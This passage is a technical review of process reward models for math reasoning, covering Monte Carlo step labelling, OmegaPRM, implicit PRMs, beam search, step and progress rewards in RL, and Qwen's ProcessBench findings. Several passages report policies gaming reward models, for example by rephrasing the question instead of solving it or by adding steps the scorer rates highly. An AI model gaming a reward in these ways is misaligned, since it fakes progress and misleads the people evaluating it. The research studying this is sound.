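Some accounts of o1's training went further than the evidence allowed. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* states that the training rewarded "desired reasoning steps", just after noting that OpenAI had not disclosed its details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers believed o1 had learned from human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, and compared this to the 2023 paper. In that paper, however, people mostly graded steps that a model had written.

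OpenAI's researchers disclosed little about how o1 was trained. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that a model trained with the new method outscored all of the team's earlier "bespoke systems" for mathematics. It had also begun to backtrack and try another approach when it got stuck. He did not name the earlier systems, though the 2023 PRM pipeline would fit the description. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024) explained that o1 developed its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. When an audience member asked whether the reward model had focused on mathematics, they talked about the range of subjects o1 was good at and did not describe the reward model.

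By December 2024 Lambert had changed position, arguing in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could have produced o1 without step rewards. Lambert's team had trained a model on outcome rewards for longer than was useful, and it had started writing phrases like "wait, let me check that". Lambert still thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples, and other models to judge intermediate steps when a final answer was wrong. OpenAI's announcement and its researchers' interviews are consistent with either of Lambert's accounts.

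## 2023–2024: step labels without human annotators, used in search and training

OpenAI had hired people to label steps, which few other groups could afford. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a sampling procedure that needs only problems with known answers. Much of the following year's PRM research used this procedure or tried to improve on it. Cheap labels also let researchers try training a policy on a PRM's scores, which OpenAI had left out.

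### Completing a solution many times

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. That is the step's value, as opposed to its correctness, although they call the resulting model a PRM. The usual name for the procedure is Monte Carlo labelling, and it works like this:

1. A model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer, and a program splits the solution into steps.
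2. For each step, a model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then writes the rest K separate times.
3. A program compares the K final answers with the stored answer and counts the matches, m.
4. The count becomes the step's label, in either a soft or a hard form:

$$\text{soft} = \frac{m}{K}, \qquad \text{hard} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

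Bea's second line in the fraction problem, 5x = 2(3x − 7), is correct. If 2 of 8 completions from that line reach 14, its soft label is 0.25 and its hard label is 1. If none of the 8 completions from the wrong third line reach 14, both labels for that line are 0. The hard label is 1 whether one completion succeeds or all eight do.

For the main dataset, two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. The completer was Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, with K = 8. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, which the researchers describe as four times the size of PRM800K. They trained their PRM on the hard labels because a language model can learn those by predicting one of two special tokens.

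The PRM chose among 256 candidate solutions per problem. With solutions from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, its choices were correct on 47.0% of OpenAI's 500 MATH test problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the figures were 93.3%, 92.6% and 88.2%, respectively. With solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH was larger, at 44.5% to 40.4%. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy kept rising with 70-billion-parameter reward models but fell with 7-billion-parameter ones.

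On MATH, the automatic labels also produced a better PRM than OpenAI's human ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of their dataset and partly to PRM800K's use of GPT-4 solutions, which differ from those of open models. Snell and colleagues had the same trouble with Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N could exploit a PRM trained on PRM800K, so they switched to Monte Carlo labels on PaLM 2's own solutions. These comparisons suggest that step labels transfer poorly from one policy to another, which favours any method that is easy to repeat for each new policy. They don't show that sampling labels steps more accurately than humans do.

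### How sampled labels go wrong

Suppose a step is correct but the problem is hard, and the completer succeeds from there only 5% of the time. The probability that all 8 completions fail, and the procedure marks the correct step as wrong, is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

The opposite error occurs when the completer recovers from a wrong step, or reaches the right answer by luck. If that happens 10% of the time, at least one of 8 completions will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57, and the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. Sampling more completions reduces one kind of error and increases the other:

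| Completions (K) | Correct step with 5% success, marked wrong | Wrong step with 10% success, marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 34% |
| 8 | 66% | 57% |
| 32 | 19% | 97% |

Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing threshold and converge to the step's true value as the number of completions grows. But in this example the correct step's true value is 0.05 and the wrong step's is 0.10, so even perfect estimates would rank the wrong step higher. This can easily happen when the two steps come from problems of different difficulty.

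Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had annotated by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and K = 4, 86% of the hard labels were correct. Accuracy fell as K rose above 4, which they attributed to wrong steps being labeled correct. Matching each step against reference solutions, as Li and colleagues had done in 2022, gave about 75% accuracy.

The 86% probably overstates the quality of the labels used in training. The completer in this check was ten times the size of the one that labelled the main dataset, and GSM8K problems are easy enough that a completer usually succeeds from a correct start. The labels were also markedly worse when the completer had not been trained on the problems, so Wang and colleagues concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. They did not report a similar check on MATH, where correct steps with low success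 rates should be much more common. Qwen's researchers published broader evidence against Monte Carlo labels in January 2025.

Some later methods allocate samples more selectively. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), for example, starts with 6 completions for a step and allows up to 32.

### Finding the first error by halving

Labelling every step of a ten-step solution with K = 8 takes 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that needs fewer. It uses OpenAI's finding that labels up to the first wrong step are enough to train a PRM, so labelling only requires finding that step.

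OmegaPRM finds the first error by binary search. Take an eight-step solution with a wrong answer. The completer first continues from the end of step 4. If any completion succeeds, the method treats steps 1 to 4 as sound and searches the second half. It then tries step 6, which also leads to some successes, and step 7, which leads to none, so step 7 is the first error. With 8 completions per check, this takes 24 completions, compared with 64 for checking every step. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

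This works even when a solution has no natural steps. Luo and colleagues treated any run of tokens as a step and aimed to split each solution into 16 pieces, because they suspected that a PRM doesn't need steps that make sense to a reader.

They also kept every completion and arranged them in a tree, so that a completion sampled to test one solution could later become a solution to search. The method prefers completions with wrong answers that start from a point where most attempts succeed, since these contain mistakes the policy should have avoided. The idea comes from OpenAI's "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, with the completer's success rate taking the place of the PRM's score. Each candidate completion r from partial solution s gets a priority of

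$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1 - \text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L},$$

where MC(s) is the fraction of completions from s that succeed and len(r) is the completion's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500. A 500-token wrong completion gets a priority of 0.84 if 90% of attempts from the same point succeed, and 0.48 if 10% do. A separate term gives a bonus to parts of the tree that the search has rarely visited.

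For the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the step-by-step method's 200,000. Halving alone would cut the checks on a 16-piece solution only from 16 to about four, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere, presumably from reusing completions. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of the labels.

A false failure does more damage in a binary search than when every step is checked separately, where it spoils only one label. At the midpoint, it sends the search into the wrong half, and a correct step ends up labeled as the error. Luo and colleagues tried to limit the damage by having the model attempt each problem 32 times and dropping problems it always or never solved. But a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has about an 81% chance of passing this filter, and a correct first step on it still has about a 66% chance of looking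 wrong.

Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from plain majority voting over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by PRM score added the other 2.2 points, or 11 problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's data matched plain voting. With the open model Gemma 2 27B, the PRM added more, raising accuracy from 54.7% to 58.2%.

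Wang and colleagues found no real difference between PRMs trained on soft and hard labels. Luo and colleagues' PRM, however, did better with soft labels, correctly classifying 70.1% of a small set of labelled steps from MATH, compared with 63.3% with hard labels.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an outcome reward model in a particular mathematical form and showed that step scores can then be computed from it, so no step labels are needed. They call the result an implicit PRM.

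The method starts with two copies of a language model. One, π_ref, stays fixed, and the other, π_θ, learns. The score of a whole solution y is the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two copies give it, times a constant β:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training uses only outcome labels. It raises r(y) for solutions with correct answers, making them more probable under π_θ than under π_ref, and lowers r(y) for the rest, making them less probable.

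A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each part given what came before. The log of a product is a sum, so the solution's score splits into one term per step:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here h_t stands for the problem and all the steps before step t. Each term is the process reward for its step. Splitting a sum into terms doesn't by itself show that the terms mean anything. The justification comes from the running total after step t, which Yuan and colleagues call q_t. Write p for the solution so far and z for a possible way of finishing it, and average e^{r/β} over all the ways that π_ref might finish:

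$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid p)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(p)\,\pi_\theta(z \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid p)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid p) = \frac{\pi_\theta(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)}$$

The two π_ref(z | p) terms cancel, and the remaining probabilities sum to 1. Taking the log and multiplying by β gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

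The running total therefore predicts the average final score over possible completions, without the need to sample any. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction, q_t − q_{t−1}.

The exponential gives good completions more weight in the average. Yuan and colleagues prove that q_t lies between the ordinary average of the final scores, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. They argue that this should make q_t more accurate than either label, since soft labels tend to underestimate a step and hard labels tend to overestimate it. But they set β to 0.05, which can put q_t very near the maximum. For example, if a partial solution has two equally likely completions, scoring 0 and −1, q_t is about −0.03, while the ordinary average is −0.5.

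The derivation holds for any π_θ, even one that has learned nothing, so it guarantees only that the step scores predict the model's own score for the finished solution. Whether that score is accurate depends on the outcome training, and an ORM can reward solutions like Carl's, in which two errors cancel.

Yuan and colleagues trained their implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested best-of-N on MATH with three solution-writing models and three sample sizes. The best version, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4%. A version trained on single solutions averaged 48.4%. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems and solutions, averaged 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as the single-solution version. Another implicit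 PRM, trained with a method called KTO, averaged 45.7%, below Math-Shepherd, so the form of the score doesn't guarantee a good PRM.

Adding Monte Carlo step labels to the implicit PRM brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and there may be better ways to train on them. In a control experiment, they ranked solutions by the probabilities that the untrained Llama model gave to the steps, and the average was 45.8%. The three models averaged about 39% with a single attempt, so more than half the benefit was available without training a reward model.

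*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists six later methods that also avoid step labels. PRIME, a later reinforcement learning method, uses implicit step scores as rewards.

### What search gained, and where it stopped

Snell and colleagues tested whether a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is more useful while a solution is being written than after it is finished. They sampled 16 solutions per training problem from PaLM 2 and 16 completions from every step, and trained the PRM on the resulting soft labels. They compared best-of-N with beam search on the 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions.

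The beam search ran for up to 40 rounds. With a budget of 16 solutions and a width of 4, for example, each round kept the four partial solutions that the PRM scored highest and sampled four continuations of each from the policy. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N with small budgets. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets beam search often did worse.

The pattern depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often PaLM 2 solved each problem in 2,048 attempts. They divided the problems into five equal groups:

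| Difficulty for PaLM 2 | Effect of beam search |
|---|---|
| Levels 1–2 (easiest) | accuracy fell as the budget grew, while best-of-N's did not |
| Levels 3–4 | consistently better than best-of-N |
| Level 5 (hardest) | almost no progress with any method |

Their explanation is that on easy problems the PRM's judgements are already mostly right, so searching harder mainly amplifies its mistakes. Some searches produced solutions of only one or two steps that the PRM still scored highly. On medium-difficulty problems, the policy rarely finds a correct solution by itself, and the PRM's guidance along the way helps more than its mistakes hurt. On the hardest problems, the search has few good steps to choose from.

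A third method, lookahead search, has the policy write up to k further steps before the PRM scores a candidate. For the same budget, it generally did worse than the other methods, even though the extra steps should make the scores more accurate. Part of the reason is that Snell and colleagues count each of its solutions as using k + 1 times as much of the budget. They also suspect that lookahead search, as the most powerful method, exploits the PRM the most.

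Choosing the best method for each difficulty level with 16 samples nearly matched best-of-N with 64. It worked almost as well when difficulty was estimated from the PRM's average score instead of the true success rate. However, either measure of difficulty required 2,048 samples per problem, which the comparison did not count.

Snell and colleagues also ranked finished solutions by the PRM's score for the last step alone, as one would use an ORM's score, and the PRM still beat an actual ORM. They suggest that training on step labels gives the model a better internal representation of solutions, even when its intermediate scores aren't used. However, the PRM did poorly on solutions from a version of PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise its answers, and an ORM trained on that version's output did better. A fixed PRM may have the same problem in reinforcement learning, because the policy changes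 throughout training.

Later comparisons agree that no search method is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best choice depends on the policy and the PRM as well as the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen method, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on the 500 MATH problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found no method that was best in every setting.

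### Step rewards in training

Wang and colleagues also used their PRM to train policies. Standard PPO with a reward model gives one reward at the end of each solution. Their version gives one at the end of every step. The table compares it with PPO against an ORM, with one attempt per problem:

| Policy and training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before PPO | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% |
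| PPO with step rewards | 73.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B before PPO | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO with ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards outperformed the baseline in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the baseline was another learned model, and the experiment doesn't show whether step rewards would have beaten a verifiable reward, which was available because every training problem had a known answer.

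The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. Before PPO, using it to choose among Mistral's solutions to the MATH test problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes a version with step rewards. Its PRM learned from labels made in the Math-Shepherd way. The PRM scores every step of every solution in a group, and the method normalises each step's reward against the whole collection R of these rewards:

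$$\tilde{r}_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here r_{i,j} is the reward for step j of solution i. The advantage of a token in step k is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step to the end:

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{j \geq k} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

Suppose a group contains only Bea's solution and the correct one, each with four steps. The PRM gives 0.9 to every correct step and 0.1 to Bea's last two. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.346, so the normalized reward is 0.58 for each correct step and −1.73 for each of Bea's last two.

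| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2.31 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| Bea's solution | −2.31 | −2.89 | −3.46 | −1.73 |

The step with the mistake gets the largest penalty. Outcome-based GRPO can't do this because it gives every token the same advantage. But Bea's two good lines still get large penalties, since their sums include all the steps that follow. The sums also depend on the number of steps, so a policy could raise its advantage by adding more steps that the PRM scores highly. Later work found policies exploiting step rewards in similar ways.

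DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 144,000 questions, with 64 solutions for each. Its accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put the gain from using step rewards instead of outcome rewards at only 1–2%, and wrote that results like this raised "serious doubts" about the usefulness of automatically labelled PRMs.

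### Rewarding progress instead of value

Setlur and colleagues, most of them at Google, thought the problem was what the step rewards measured. A Monte Carlo PRM estimates value, the chance of success after a step, which depends heavily on how promising the solution already was. If one step lowers that chance from 0.55 to 0.50 and another raises it from 0.10 to 0.30, beam search by value ranks the first step higher even though it made success less likely.

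They proposed rewarding progress, meaning the change in value that a step brings about. In their notation a partial solution is a state s, the next step is an action a, and Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking it:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

The superscript μ refers to a prover policy, a second model whose chance of finishing the solution defines the value. The model trained to predict progress is called a process advantage verifier, or PAV. When the policy π is trained, each step's effective reward is Q^π + αA^μ, where α sets the weight given to progress.

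The prover has to be a different policy from the one being trained. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards already favours steps that raise the trained policy's own chance of success, at least on average over many samples. Adding a reward for progress measured by that same policy would change the size of the expected update but not its direction.

Strong provers don't necessarily give better rewards. A very capable prover succeeds from almost any partial solution, so no step appears to make a difference. A very weak one fails from almost all of them, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with a prover that samples K completions from the policy and succeeds if any is right. If the policy's chance of success is Q, this prover's is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Take a good step from which the policy succeeds 30% of the time and a bad one from which it succeeds 10% of the time:

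| K | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

K = 4 also worked best in their search experiments. The prover can be weaker than the policy. With a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover gave better results than using the 27-billion-parameter model as the prover. Their theoretical analysis, which assumes the values are known exactly, shows that a good prover must distinguish strongly between the steps the policy might take, and that its ranking of them must not conflict too much with the policy's own.

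On MATH, beam search with a PAV was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. Setlur and colleagues also used progress rewards to train Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which improved by 11 and 15 points respectively. Both scored more than 7 points higher than policies trained on outcomes alone, and the 2-billion-parameter policy reached the same accuracy as its outcome-trained counterpart with about a sixth of the training samples.

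They attribute this to exploration. An outcome reward penalises every step of a failed solution, while a progress reward can still reinforce the useful steps, so the policy keeps trying approaches that have not yet succeeded. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy trained with outcome rewards solved fewer problems than the model did before reinforcement learning, and the policy trained with progress rewards solved more than either.

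In one experiment, policies rewarded directly for the value of each step learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. With a strong prover, a step that merely restates the question has high value, because the prover can still solve the problem afterwards. Such a step makes no progress, so a progress reward gives it no credit.

### The size of the experiments

| Training run | Policy | Longest text | Amount of training | Advantage of step rewards |
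|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 512 tokens | questions from an expanded GSM8K and MATH set | 0.8–2.4 points over an ORM |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 7B | 1,024 tokens | 144,000 questions, 64 solutions each | 1–2% |
| Setlur and colleagues | 2B and 9B | 512 tokens | 320,000 and 160,000 solutions | over 7 points |

The largest gain came from a small run with short solutions, and it doesn't account for the computation used to label the PAV's training data. Setlur and colleagues trained each PAV on over 300,000 partial solutions, with 20 completions for each, or at least 6 million completions in total. The 2-billion-parameter policy wrote only 320,000 solutions in all of its reinforcement learning. A sixfold reduction in those samples doesn't make up for the labeling unless the same PAV can serve many training runs, or outcome rewards can't reach the same accuracy however long training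 lasts. The second was a serious possibility in 2024, since training with progress rewards ended with higher accuracy.

Longer solutions take much more compute to label because they have more steps and each completion is longer. The compute needed to label every step therefore grows with the square of the length. With eight completions per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes about as much text as 40 whole solutions, while labelling a 200-step solution takes about as much as 800, each twenty times longer. Binary search and implicit PRMs avoid most of this computation, but none of the three training runs in the table tested either.

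It was also unclear whether a fixed scorer could remain useful throughout a long training run. Setlur and colleagues found that their provers fell behind the policy within a few updates, yet the PAVs remained useful for thousands more. They expected updated provers to do better but could not run that experiment. One remedy, described in *DeepSeekMath*, is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, mixed with 10% of its earlier data. At the scale of a frontier model, that would mean repeatedly producing new step labels for a policy that writes ever longer solutions.

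## January 2025: Qwen's report on faulty labels and misleading tests

By late 2024, researchers had several cheap ways to label steps but no good way to check the PRMs trained on those labels. Most papers reported best-of-N accuracy, which measures only whether final answers are correct. Qwen, the language-model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, published a direct test of how well models judge steps in December 2024 and a critical study of its own PRMs a month later.

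### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. A model being tested must identify that step or judge the whole solution correct. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000) and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Some models start a new paragraph after every line and others rarely start one, so the researchers used another model to redivide each solution into logically complete paragraphs, which count as the steps.

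One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. Its third paragraph then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so the solution ends with 28 instead of 152. A model earns credit only if it identifies the third paragraph as the location of the first error.

The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three of them read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues threw out about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The experts had hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which OpenAI had withheld from its labellers. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the test, the first three experts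 agreed on only 47.8%. The researchers acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, and that the discarded solutions may have involved the hardest problems.

The test score, F1, combines two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies exactly the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of a and b, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model that approves everything scores zero. One PRM passed 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors, giving it an F1 of 7.7. The overall score is the mean of the F1 scores on the four sets.

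### Public PRMs against prompted models

Zheng and colleagues tested public PRMs alongside general language models that had only a prompt asking them to check the solution. The table shows some of the F1 scores:

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
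| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every model did worse on the harder sets, but the public PRMs' scores fell the most. Skywork's score dropped from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The exception was a PRM that Qwen trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labeled dataset. Its scores fell much less, even though the dataset covers only MATH problems.

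The prompted models had the advantage of writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the best of them were also much larger than the PRMs. Prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 5.1 and 32.6, no better than most of the PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 with a prompt and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. Training on step labels therefore helped a great deal at a fixed size, but it didn't make a small PRM as good a checker as a large general model.

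### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind ProcessBench, began with the standard method. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and labelled every step by Monte Carlo, with eight completions per step. None of the resulting PRMs beat majority voting at picking solutions, and they were far worse at locating errors than the PRM trained on human labels.

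To find out why, they trained PRMs on labels from different sources. A Monte Carlo procedure and a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels again came from PRM800K. In the best-of-8 test, each PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its score was its average accuracy on seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
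|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The three PRMs' best-of-8 scores are also close together, and all are below majority voting's 66.2.

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best at finding errors on GSM8K and the worst on Omni-MATH. This fits the known weakness of Monte Carlo labels on hard problems, where the completer often fails after a correct step and sometimes succeeds after a wrong one. On OlympiadBench, the same PRM passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions and located only 12.7% of the errors.

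The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the model judge is the cleanest because only the labels differ. The human labels cover other problems and another model's solutions, so the score of 56.5 doesn't isolate the effect of human labelling. Still, the model trained on the smallest dataset was the best at finding errors, by ten points.

### Why best-of-N gave the wrong impression

Best-of-N gives a PRM credit when the chosen solution has the right final answer. Suppose only one of eight solutions reaches the correct answer, 14, and it is Carl's, with its two sign errors. A PRM that misses the errors picks his solution and gets credit, while a more accurate PRM that detects them picks another solution and gets none.

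Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had annotators check right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The share with at least one wrong step was 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. Among right-answer solutions in ProcessBench, which come from a wider range of models, the share rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues took this as a limitation of reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, but they did not test how much it harms training.

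ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. On these, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels located 22.2% of the errors, the one trained on the model judge's labels located 26.2%, and the one trained on human labels located 38.2%. This ranking is again the reverse of the best-of-8 ranking. Every public PRM from other groups located less than 30%.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score. Under product or minimum scoring, the lowest step score largely decides where a solution ranks. In four public PRMs it fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of the responses:

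| PRM | Lowest score on the final step |
|---|---|
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | 54.6% |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | 52.9% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 44.5% |
| Skywork, 7B | 42.2% |

These solutions usually have several steps, so a share that high suggests the PRMs were ranking solutions largely by whether the answer looked right. Zhang and colleagues call this a shift from process to outcome, and they blame the practice of tuning PRMs for best-of-N.

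The shift seems real, but its cause is less certain. The two EurusPRM models are implicit PRMs, which derive their step scores from a model trained on outcome labels, so it is unsurprising that those scores partly reflect the final answer. When Qwen trained its own PRM on Math-Shepherd's public data, the lowest score fell on the final step in only 9.8% of responses, against 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd model. But that Qwen PRM located only 3.8% of the errors in right-answer solutions, the worst result of all, so a PRM can avoid the drift towards outcomes and still judge steps poorly.

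### Which step score to use

The best-of-8 figures above use product scoring, which puts the Monte Carlo PRM at a disadvantage because its last score already reflects the earlier steps. Once a solution has stated its answer, nothing is left to complete, so the Monte Carlo label on the last step records only whether the answer is right. Scoring by that step amounts to using the PRM as an ORM, which Zhang and colleagues concede departs from the purpose of a PRM.

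Human labels differ because each one applies to a single step. PRM800K contains few steps that come after an error, so a PRM trained on it might well rate x = 7 as correct. Last-step scoring could then miss the error on Bea's third line.

The best-of-8 results fit this reasoning, though not equally well:

| Source of labels | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
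| Model judge | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Human | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

With last-step scoring, the Monte Carlo PRM slightly outperforms majority voting. For the PRM trained on human labels, the minimum works best, and the product beats the last score by only 0.2 points. Last-step scoring is not always best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, however. Two public models from the RLHFlow project, trained on labels produced by a method similar to Math-Shepherd's, both did better with the product (64.2 and 64.9) than with the last score (63.9 and 63.1). Anyone using a PRM would do well to test all three methods.

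### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues use consensus filtering to deal with noisy labels. They give each solution hard Monte Carlo labels, which treat a step as wrong only if all eight completions from that step fail. A model judge then checks the same solution step by step. The solution stays in the training set only if both methods place the first error at the same step.

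On the 860,000 solutions, this kept about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on the remaining 350,000 scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, almost the same as the 46.5 from all of the judge's labels and well above the 40.1 from all of the Monte Carlo labels. In a larger trial, filtering cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million:

| Training data | Hard labels, F1 | Soft labels, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million, unfiltered | 40.2 | 40.2 |
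| 1.5 million, filtered | 66.5 | 49.3 |

F1 stayed at about 40 when the unfiltered data grew from 860,000 samples to 3 million. Removing half of those 3 million samples then raised F1 by 26 points when training used hard labels, so the main obstacle was bad labels rather than too little data.

Hard labels suit this procedure better than soft ones. Bea's correct second line had a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. If the judge also places her first error on the third line, then 1 is the right label for the second, and 0.25 trains the PRM to score a correct step too low. Before filtering, other noise in the labels hid this difference between hard and soft labels. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more successful completions before counting a step as correct. Performance got worse as they raised the threshold, and F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5 at the strictest setting.

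Two methods can agree and still be wrong, since both could miss the same subtle error. The solutions they disagree on also probably include many of the difficult ones most needed for training a PRM.

### The released models

Using these methods, Qwen trained and released PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The natural comparison is with Qwen's existing 72-billion-parameter ORM:

| Scorer | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
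|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen ORM, 72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |

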